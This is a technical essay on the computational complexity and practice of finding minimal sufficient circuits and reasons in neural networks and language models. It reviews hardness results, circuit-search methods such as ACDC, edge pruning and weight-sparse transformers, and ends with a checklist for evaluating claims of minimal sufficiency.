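| Features fixed | Probability that the output is still 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 75% |
| x | 50% |
| y | 100% |
| x and y | 100% |

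If deletion starts with y, it keeps y, because fixing x alone gives only 50%. It then frees x and returns {y}, although the empty set would have been enough. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that finding even a minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard for decision trees, although deletion quickly finds an ordinary minimal reason for them.

They also found that the global version can be easier. In the example, the average agreement over all four inputs rises from 62.5% with nothing fixed to 75% with either feature fixed and 100% with both. Bassan and colleagues prove that this average never falls when more features are fixed, so deletion works again. When the probabilities come from a finite dataset, deletion finds a minimal global reason in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network. This result is little help to a regularity theorist, because clause 1 allows no exceptions.

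### Small sufficient circuits

Adolfi and colleagues asked similar questions about the neurons of multilayer perceptrons. Their basic problem is to decide, given an input and a number u, whether a circuit with at most u neurons produces the full network's output on that input. Removed neurons contribute nothing, as in zero patching. Running a proposed circuit once is enough to test it, so the problem is in NP.

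To prove that it is NP-hard, they turn the clique problem into a network. For cliques of three people, the network has four layers:

- one input neuron, which switches on all the neurons in the next layer;
- one neuron for each person;
- one neuron for each pair of people who know each other, active only if both of their neurons are;
- one output neuron, which gives 1 only if at least three pair neurons are active.

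Suppose the full network outputs 1, and we look for a circuit of at most eight neurons that does the same. It must include the input, the output and three pair neurons, which leaves at most three neurons for people. Three people form only three pairs, so they must all know one another. Such a circuit therefore exists exactly when the group contains a clique of three. For cliques of k people, the limit is k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons.

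The network has four layers, one input, one output and connection weights of 1 however large the group is, and the size of the circuit depends only on k. The problem is therefore W[1]-hard even if we treat the depth, the weights and the size of the circuit as small. Adolfi and colleagues use a similar construction to show that finding small sufficient *reasons* is NP-hard and W[1]-hard even with one hidden layer, although Barceló and colleagues had found evidence that deeper networks are harder to explain.

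The problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the total number of neurons, since one can try every subset. The 34 neurons in Hadad and colleagues' MNIST network have about 17 billion subsets, and each extra neuron doubles the number. But a large number of candidates does not by itself make a search hard. Adolfi and colleagues point out that fast algorithms can find the cheapest network of roads to connect a set of towns, even though there are exponentially many candidates.

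They also rule out five kinds of approximation:

- always coming within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum;
- coming as close to the minimum as one likes, in proportion, by allowing more time;
- always being fast, and right on all but a few problems;
- always being fast, and right with high probability;
- always being right, and fast with high probability.

The second result leaves open an algorithm that guarantees a circuit at most, say, twice the minimum size.

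The next table compares several of their problems. What they call a necessary circuit is a blocking set.

| Question | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a blocking set with at most u neurons? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k or fewer neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
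| How many sufficient circuits have at most u neurons? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit | P | open |
| Find a minimal circuit of any size | open | open |

The third question helps find backups and is manageable if the given set is small. For ten suspected neurons and one input, answering it takes at most 1,024 runs of the network.

### Claims about types

Harbecke's definition is about types of phenomena, so it belongs in the right-hand column. Checking a circuit for one input takes one test run, but checking a circuit for all inputs takes a test on each, which brings back the second quantifier. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why circuits often match a network on a dataset but fail outside it.

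Their proof that the global problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete is close in subject to clause 2. It starts from the problem of deciding, for a disjunction that covers every possible case, whether some k of its disjuncts cover every case on their own. They build a network that has two neurons for each disjunct and outputs 1 whenever any disjunct holds. A circuit that works on all inputs must keep enough disjuncts to cover every case, so finding the smallest circuit means finding the shortest disjunction that still does so.

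Clause 2 requires only that no disjunct be superfluous, not that the disjunction be the shortest possible. Given a complete list of minimally sufficient conditions, we could go through it and drop each condition whose cases the remaining ones cover, using one coNP check per condition. The difficulty is obtaining the list, which may be exponentially long.

For inputs, claims about types can be easier than claims about single cases. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) considers which inputs a fixed system needs in order to respond correctly in every case. If every combination of values can occur, the only minimal set contains exactly the inputs that can change the response in at least one case, so we can test each input separately. Each test is coNP-complete for systems described by logic circuits, and also for neural networks, because a few ReLU neurons can imitate each logic gate. If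 some combinations cannot occur, there may be several minimal sets, and finding one within a size limit is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Simas also gives an example in which testing on a dataset understates how much of the input a classifier needs. A digit classifier received images as 16 blocks with four possible values each. Eleven blocks were enough to determine its answers on 510 held-out inputs, but it needed 15 over all 4.3 billion possible combinations. The classifier's decision-tree structure made it possible to establish the second figure without trying every combination.

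Components offer no such shortcut. The six-component XOR network has five minimal circuits even though all its inputs can occur.

### Minimal circuits of any size

Clause 1 sets no limit on the size of a minimally sufficient condition. The corresponding problem is to find a minimal circuit of any size. Adolfi and colleagues list this problem as open, both for one input and for all inputs, and no later work seems to have settled it. Hadad and colleagues' theorem covers only monotonic tests of faithfulness, for which deletion is enough.

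Without monotonicity, we can be sure that a circuit is minimal only if we rule out every smaller circuit inside it. For one input, we could do this with a solver for NP problems. We would use it to look for a faithful circuit strictly inside the current one, move to that circuit if it exists, and repeat until there is none. This takes at most as many rounds as there are neurons. Whether a fast algorithm could do this without the solver is still open.

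If the analyst decides in advance that some neurons must stay, the answer is no, assuming that P ≠ NP. The argument is short, though it does not appear in Adolfi and colleagues' paper. Take any logical formula with n variables and build a network as follows:

1. The first hidden layer has n neurons, one per variable. Each gives 1 if present and 0 if removed.
2. The later layers output 1 if these values make the formula true, or if all n neurons are present.
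3. Only the n neurons are candidates for removal.

The full set of n neurons is faithful, and it is minimal exactly when no smaller set makes the formula true. An algorithm that returned any minimal set would therefore let us decide whether the formula can be true, after a simple check of the case where all the variables are 1. Restricted searches like this are common in practice. For example, Hadad and colleagues always kept the fully connected layers of their traffic-sign network. If every neuron is a candidate, removing later neurons can change the formula itself, so the argument no longer works as it stands.

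The same construction raises a doubt about another of Adolfi and colleagues' results, that counting the minimal circuits for one input is #P-complete. Their proof that the problem is hard seems sound, but their proof that it belongs to #P assumes a fast way to verify that a circuit is minimal.

Binary search quickly finds a quasi-minimal circuit for one input, but such circuits are a weak substitute. Each contains a neuron whose removal is known to make the circuit unfaithful. If faithfulness is monotonic, that neuron belongs to every minimal circuit inside the quasi-minimal one, which is enough for clause 1. Otherwise it may belong to none of them. For example, with just the first three components of the XOR network, v₁ = x₂ and v₂ = v₃ = x₁, removing v₂ changes the output when x₁ is 1, but the only minimal circuit that works on all inputs is {v₁}.

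### The refuted hypothesis

These results depend on different unproven assumptions.

| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| No fast algorithm checks sufficient reasons for every network or finds small circuits for one input | P ≠ NP |
| No fast algorithm finds minimum reasons or small circuits for all inputs | P ≠ NP |
| These last two problems are harder than anything in NP | NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ |
| No fast algorithm comes as close as one likes to the minimum circuit | P ≠ NP |
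| No fast algorithm counts sufficient circuits | P ≠ NP |
| The three probabilistic kinds of approximation fail | P ≠ NP and other standard conjectures |
| Keeping the depth and the circuit size small does not help | FPT ≠ W[1] |

The last assumption lost much of its support in October 2026. Until then, many theorists had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that beats every such bound. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the exponent in OpenAI's running time is proportional to n log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose core an internal model found without human input. By late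 November there was also a simpler refutation, described in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

Neither company's algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the refutation does not affect P ≠ NP or any result that rests on it. The hypothesis implies that FPT ≠ W[1], because a fixed-parameter algorithm for cliques would lead to an algorithm for 3-SAT that breaks the hypothesis. The refutation removes this argument for FPT ≠ W[1], but it does not show that FPT = W[1].

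The remaining case for FPT ≠ W[1] is less formal. The lecture slides *Lower bounds for parameterized problems* state the assumption in two ways. The first is that no fixed-parameter algorithm finds cliques. The second is that none can tell whether a theoretical computer that may choose between several next steps can stop after k steps. The second is plausible because trying the choices seems to be the only general way to find out.

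The hypothesis had also implied, as Computational Complexity notes, that finding a clique of k people takes time that grows roughly as n to a power proportional to k. Trying every set of k people would then be close to the best possible method. FPT ≠ W[1] does not give such a precise bound.

Nothing has changed for anyone running a solver. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's paper to calculate the input size at which its algorithm starts to improve on trying every assignment. The faster of the algorithm's two versions still tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory. His calculation does not cover Anthropic's algorithm.

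### Worst cases and trained networks

The networks in these proofs are built from cliques and formulas, and training might never produce anything like them. Some experiments support this objection. Checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, yet VeriX's checks were quick on average, and Shi and colleagues found that two networks of the same design compiled to very different sizes. The difficulty therefore depends on what a network has learned, which a worst-case theorem does not measure.

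Adolfi and colleagues reply that too little is known about the structure of trained networks to assume that it helps. They also think experiments fit their theory. Fast methods for finding circuits in language models often return circuits that are unfaithful outside the test data or contain unnecessary parts, and the results vary with the task and the settings. They would expect this if such methods can solve only the quasi-minimal version of the problem.

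The first part of the reply is stronger than the second. Circuits may also be unfaithful and unstable because of the choice of patching values or averaging over prompts, regardless of how hard the search is. But the quick checks were done on small networks, and a short average time per check does not show that finding a minimum set would be quick. In Ignatiev and colleagues' MNIST experiments, a solver found minimal reasons but ran out of time searching for minimum ones.

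Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure, such as redundancy, that makes circuits easier to find. If many circuits produce the same behaviour, a search is more likely to find one, but the analyst then has more rival explanations to choose between. They suggest studying the weights of trained networks to learn which conditions make the search easy, as a basis for a theory of average cases.

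## What can be computed for large trained models

The networks with certified circuits are tiny compared with current language models. The traffic-sign network, the largest that Hadad and colleagues used, has about 273,000 parameters. GPT-2 small has about 124 million, and Qwen3.5-27B, a language model from 2026, has 27 billion, about 100,000 times as many as the traffic-sign network. VeriX produced input explanations for a network with 106,416 ReLU units, but only by using an incomplete verifier, so those explanations may not be minimal. Larger certified examples may exist, but Hadad and colleagues say verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models.

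Language models are hard to verify because of their architecture as well as their size. They are transformers, which combine MLP blocks with attention heads. Verifiers can give exact answers for ReLU networks because these networks are piecewise linear. Attention heads lack this property because they multiply activations together and use exponentials to compute how much weight to give each position, so verifiers usually have to rely on approximate bounds.

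The number of checks also grows with model size. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts over 79,000 edges in gemma-2-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model. Hadad and colleagues needed about 41 seconds per filter on CIFAR-10. At 41 seconds per edge, one pass of the deletion algorithm over gemma-2-2b would take more than five weeks, and each check on such a large model would probably take much longer. Methods that work on larger models therefore either accept a weaker guarantee or train a different network.

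### Sufficiency with exceptions

A probabilistic sufficient reason only has to fix the output most of the time. Let x be an input and D a probability distribution over inputs. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues count a set of features S as sufficient with probability δ if

Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ, where z is drawn from D.

At least a fraction δ of the random inputs that agree with x on the features in S must get the same output as x.

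Anyone who can run a model can estimate this probability, however large the model is. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, 38,000 random completions give an estimate within one percentage point of the true value with 99.9% confidence. The deletion algorithm needs one estimate per feature. For an image with 784 pixels, about 71,000 completions per estimate would give 99.9% confidence that all 784 estimates are that accurate.

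But sampling cannot show that there are no exceptions. If 3,000 random completions all give the same output, we can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.1% of all completions. With 100 free binary features, 0.1% is still more than 10²⁷ inputs.

Allowing exceptions also makes sufficiency non-monotonic, which is why deletion failed in the earlier example with two features. Fixing another feature rules out some completions, and if most of those gave the original output, exceptions make up a larger share of the completions that remain.

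Averaging over all inputs removes this problem. Bassan and colleagues also prove that the benefit of fixing a feature never shrinks as other features are fixed. In the same example, fixing the first feature raises the average agreement by 12.5 percentage points, and fixing the second adds another 25. They use these properties to show that, for a fixed dataset, a fast algorithm can find a global reason whose size is within a constant factor of the minimum, even for a neural network. They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee any such bound for a single input.

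These results can be less useful than they sound, depending on the choice of distribution D. If D is a dataset of photographs, a handful of x's pixel values may occur together in no other photograph, and those pixels are then sufficient with probability 1. Global reasons have the same weakness. In principle, 16 black-or-white pixels could tell 60,000 images apart, and any set of pixels that did so would fix the output on the whole dataset regardless of what the network computes. Letting every feature vary independently avoids this problem but brings back inputs that cannot occur.

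### Searching language models for circuits

The early automated searches for circuits worked by deletion. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues published ACDC, which goes through a language model's edges one at a time. It replaces each edge's activation with the one from an altered prompt, and removes the edge if the output hardly changes. A faster approach uses the network's gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, and keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) presents the search as an optimisation problem. The method gives each edge an adjustable mask and trains the masks to switch off as many edges as possible while keeping the output close to the original.

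None of these methods guarantees a minimal circuit. ACDC makes one pass over the edges, and adding components to a language model's circuit often makes it unfaithful, so deletion can stop before the circuit is minimal. Gradient estimates leave out interactions between edges. Trained masks depend on their random initialization.

Some recent work has changed which parts are considered as candidates, as well as how the search is done. Many researchers think that individual neurons in language models are too hard to interpret, so they use sparse autoencoders instead. These are separately trained networks that translate activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), found that circuits built from neurons in MLP blocks are as sparse as those built from autoencoder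 features. This helps a theory of constitution, because neurons are parts of the model, while an autoencoder's features belong to a second network.

Sun measured how much removing each edge changes performance, without choosing a circuit. In gemma-2-2b, he did this separately for 64 kinds of addition problem, one for each ordered pair of lengths from one to eight digits. He then grouped the kinds by how strongly their rankings of edge importance correlated. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, there were about five groups, including one for problems whose first number was longer and another for those whose second number was longer. For some pairs of lengths, swapping the two numbers changed the model's accuracy by more than 20%. A circuit found on one kind of addition problem may therefore not be a circuit for addition in general, although all 64 kinds formed a single group at a threshold of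 0.4.

### AND-like and OR-like components

Most searches corrupt one part of a working model at a time, which can hide backup parts, just as removing one kidney does. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analyse this problem by comparing two kinds of test:

- Noising runs the model on a normal prompt, inserts activations from an altered prompt, and keeps the parts whose corruption changes the output.
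- Denoising runs the model on the altered prompt, restores activations from the normal prompt, and keeps the parts whose restoration changes the output.

They divide the connections into a component B into three types, or gates. In an AND gate, B needs all its inputs. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input adds separately to a sum. The table shows the case of two inputs, A₁ and A₂. The columns on minimal sets come from applying the definitions of sufficient and blocking sets to these gates, assuming that the sum in an ADDER gate has to match exactly.

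| Gate | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal blocking sets | Found by noising | Found by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | {A₁, A₂} | {A₁} and {A₂} | Both inputs | At most one |
| OR | {A₁} and {A₂} | {A₁, A₂} | At most one | Both inputs |
| ADDER | {A₁, A₂} | {A₁} and {A₂} | Both inputs | Both inputs |

Suppose the output is the sum of an AND gate with inputs A₁ and A₂ and an OR gate with inputs A₃ and A₄. The smallest faithful circuits are {A₁, A₂, A₃} and {A₁, A₂, A₄}. A search that uses only noising returns one of them, depending on the order in which it tries the parts. Chen and colleagues use noising and denoising together to look for a "complete" circuit that contains all four inputs.

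A complete circuit of this kind is not minimal, because either A₃ or A₄ could be removed. But its members are exactly those that Harbecke's first clause allows as constituents, since each of the four belongs to at least one minimally sufficient set.

Chen and colleagues tested the combined search on GPT-2 small with three tasks: IOI, completing a range of years such as "from 1517 to 15", and choosing the right reflexive pronoun after a phrase like "Many girls insulted". They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged the model's performance more than removing one found by noising alone, so the combined search had missed fewer backups. The two kinds of circuit matched the full model about equally well when run alone, so a test of sufficiency would not have revealed the difference.

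The combined search was also more repeatable. The researchers ran Edge Pruning on IOI with 5,000 edges from different random starting points, then compared the resulting circuits in pairs and counted the edges that appeared in only one of the two. The combined search averaged about 510 fewer of these mismatches. The gate types on IOI also made sense. The inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from components that earlier research had assigned the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates usually joined components with different functions.

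The method for sorting edges into gates is less reliable. It assigns an edge to an ADDER gate if both noising and denoising find it. But a greedy search with noising keeps one input to each OR gate, and denoising finds that input too, so the rule would wrongly assign it to an ADDER gate. Chen and colleagues also note that the sorting goes wrong if one of the two circuits has many more edges than the other. Their claim that every circuit consists of these three gates also seems too strong. In the network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, removing one of the cancelling neurons changes the output, but removing both does not. None of the three gates behaves this way.

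### Minimally sufficient attention heads

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, searched a model with about 9 billion parameters, which they call Gemma-9B, for "minimum sufficient head circuits". A set H of attention heads qualifies if the model still performs well enough when we keep any K heads from H, remove the rest of H and leave everything outside H in place. The circuit is the smallest set that qualifies, which differs from the usual sense of a minimum sufficient set. The experiments used K = 10.

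Taken literally, this condition is too easy to meet. If H has exactly ten heads, keeping ten of them removes nothing, so any set of ten heads in the model qualifies. Chowdhary and colleagues also say that the model should perform poorly without H, which would exclude most such sets, but their formula omits this requirement.

With the extra requirement, H is a pool of interchangeable heads, any ten of which are enough alongside the rest of the model, so H resembles a large OR gate more than a minimally sufficient set. Checking every set of ten would also take a lot of computation. A pool of 30 heads, for example, contains about 30 million such sets, whereas the search samples ten at each step.

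The performance measure is also lenient. For each task, the researchers trained a simple classifier to separate correct from incorrect examples using the model's final internal state, reduced to at most five dimensions. A score of 0.5 is chance. A set of heads only had to recover a quarter of the performance lost when the most important quarter of the layers was removed. The last column of the table follows from this rule and the median scores.

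| Task | Full model | Without the most important layers | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking sums | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Judging grammar | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Checking word problems | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

For sums, a circuit counts as sufficient with a score of 0.66, although the full model scores 0.99. The measure also shows only that the model's final state contains the information, not that the model uses it to answer.

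The search found different heads in different trials, and Chowdhary and colleagues suggest that each task may have several equivalent circuits. The distribution of heads across layers was more stable, with grammar heads mostly in the first seven layers, word-problem heads in two separate bands, and heads for sums spread across the model. This distribution is useful evidence about where the model holds the information, but it does not identify a minimally sufficient set of heads.

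### Training networks to give their own reasons

If finding short sufficient reasons is hard for an existing network, one alternative is to train a network to supply them. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* calls its method sufficient subset training. The network has two outputs, a prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for each input feature, and the features with scores above a threshold form the reason. Each training step then works as follows:

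1. Run the network on the input to get a prediction and a reason.
2. Keep the features in the reason and replace all the others.
3. Run the network again on this altered input.
4. Adjust the network to make its first prediction more accurate, its second prediction more like the first, and its reason shorter.

The replacement values determine what kind of sufficiency the network learns. They can be a fixed baseline, random values, or the output of an adversarial attack that searches a small ball around the input for the most damaging values. Because the network is trained on such altered inputs, they are also closer to its training data than to an ordinary network's.

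The method works with any architecture, and the paper applies it to image and language classifiers, including some for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The paper reports that the reasons were short and faithful, that producing them took much less computation than searching an already trained network, and that the networks were about as accurate as ones trained in the ordinary way.

The method gives up the guarantee that a reason is sufficient. Training penalises reasons that fail, but some may still fail, and an attack that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists. Training also does not ensure that every feature in the reason is needed. A verifier could check both properties if the network were small enough. If the network proposed 20 pixels out of 784, one check would establish whether they were sufficient and, if they were, 20 more would reduce them to a minimal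 set.

Training a network to give short reasons also changes the network being explained. It may learn to rely on fewer features, and we can then infer little from its reasons about a network trained only for accuracy.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Training can simplify a network's internal parts too. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every update (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so a circuit can be small even when its parts are individual neurons and weights.

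They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained masks to find a small circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right completion a probability of about 86%. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activation. At the same loss, circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense (ordinary) model that was equally good at predicting code.

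The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

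Gao and colleagues call their circuits minimal, but they acknowledge that their pruning method often leaves in unnecessary nodes, some of which they removed by hand. Their best evidence that the circuits describe the full model is a successful prediction about its mistakes. One circuit determines how many square brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability.

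Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was still a challenge. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds evidence that sparsity makes a model's parts easier to understand. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

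Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, though the advantage was weaker and less consistent on a third. Drori then asked whether the circuits showed how the full models worked, and found several reasons for doubt:

- Pruning could produce behaviour that made no sense. Drori looked for a circuit that continued a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". About 30 nodes were enough to do this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she".
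- Some nodes had different roles in the circuit and in the full model. One separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.
- Pruning could find the wrong rule. In one task, the right pronoun matched the first of two names. The prompts used for pruning always named a man and a woman, so choosing the opposite gender to the second name worked equally well. In many of the 77 successful runs, the circuit failed completely when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model gave the right pronoun 81% of the time.

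These failures are possible because the pruning method selects circuits for doing the task, not for matching the full model. The nonsense circuit is sufficient for a behaviour the full model lacks, so its members cannot be constituents of that behaviour in the full model. Rescaling also contributes, because transformers adjust the overall size of their activations before producing an output, so a weak signal can become strong after pruning removes everything else. When Drori kept the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

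The criticism applies less directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues studied by hand. Drori mostly used zero patching because it gave smaller circuits, and concedes that Gao and colleagues' mean patching might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues also checked their interpretations with separate patching experiments. But their main result, the sixteenfold difference in circuit size, comes from the automatic pruning that Drori questions.

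A commenter on Drori's post who works on related methods suggests removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the components outside the circuit, instead of all of them at once. This makes it harder for pruning to rely on components whose effects happen to cancel. A circuit that still worked whichever subset was removed would be much closer to a sufficient reason.

### From sparse models to dense ones

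Most language models in use are dense, so the value of this work depends partly on whether circuits in a sparse model reveal anything about a dense one. There are some signs that they do. The same long lists caused errors in both kinds of model, and Gao and colleagues found that both kinds mostly predict the same words and symbols poorly. The researchers think transformers may learn similar circuits whether or not their weights are sparse.

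Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model directly to a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into the dense model's and back at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers.

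The main objection is that networks can do the same thing with different parts, like the two small networks that detect whether a and b match. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives some idea of how large such differences can be. Its method continues training a trained dense model until the attention heads use far fewer connections. In GPT-2, the resulting circuits overlapped with the original ones by only about 40–50%. According to the paper, the extra training is meant to reorganise the computation, so this is not a failure. But identifying the original model's constituents requires the original organisation.

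Another approach is to describe the dense model's weights differently while leaving its function almost unchanged. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices, A and B, whose entries are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B define a unit that reads from a few activations and writes to a few others. Removing a unit therefore makes a small, specific change to W.

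They applied this to one matrix at a time in GPT-2 small, three Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3.5-27B. They ranked the units by their estimated effect on a task, kept the top k, and set the others to their average activations. Their circuits preserved the same share of performance with fewer edges than those of rival methods. The Qwen3.5-27B result is impressive in scale, but it concerns the parts of a single matrix, with the rest of the model intact. The circuits are also not strictly minimal, because the search is limited to the top of one ranking, and a highly ranked unit may be unnecessary.

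GPT-2 small is the only model in which Yan and colleagues replaced every attention and MLP matrix, 48 in all. The small errors added up, so the team had to retrain the nonzero values. The retrained model predicted text as well as one they had trained to be sparse from the start (a loss of 3.44 compared with 3.45) and used less than 1% as much training text. But the objection applies again, because the values in the new matrices no longer come only from the dense model.

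Even without retraining, the units depend on how the analyst splits the matrix. Yan and colleagues also tried two exact factorisations of the same GPT-2 matrix, one of them built from random directions, and each gave different units. The sparse units gave circuits with fewer edges, which makes them easier to study but does not show that the network is really divided that way.

On balance, a sparse model's circuit is a hypothesis about a dense model, not evidence of its constituents, and the decisive experiments are those on the dense model itself. The reason for applying the circuit to the dense model is weakest when the sparse model was trained separately, because the two models' circuits may then be different disjuncts for the same behaviour. A bridge between the models makes the hypothesis testable by identifying a change that researchers can make in the dense model. Sparse factors fitted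 without retraining are closer still to the dense model, since each unit corresponds to part of one of its weight matrices.

### A checklist for claims of minimal sufficiency

Four questions cover most of what can go wrong when researchers claim that a circuit is minimal and sufficient:

1. On which inputs does the circuit work? It may work on one prompt, on average over a dataset, throughout a region or on every input. It also matters whether the circuit has to match the full model or only do the task, since Drori's nonsense circuit did a task that the full model does not do.
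2. What replaced the missing components? A circuit that works with zeros may fail with averages or with activations from other inputs. In a transformer, the rescaling of activations may also be hiding how much is missing.
3. Which kind of minimality did the researchers establish? Keeping the top of a ranking establishes none. Showing that no single component can go establishes only local minimality, unless adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful.
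4. Which alternatives did they look for? Searches with other random starting points or other orders can reveal different circuits, and denoising can reveal backups. If the researchers ran one search and reported one circuit, its members may be constituents, but components outside it may be constituents too.
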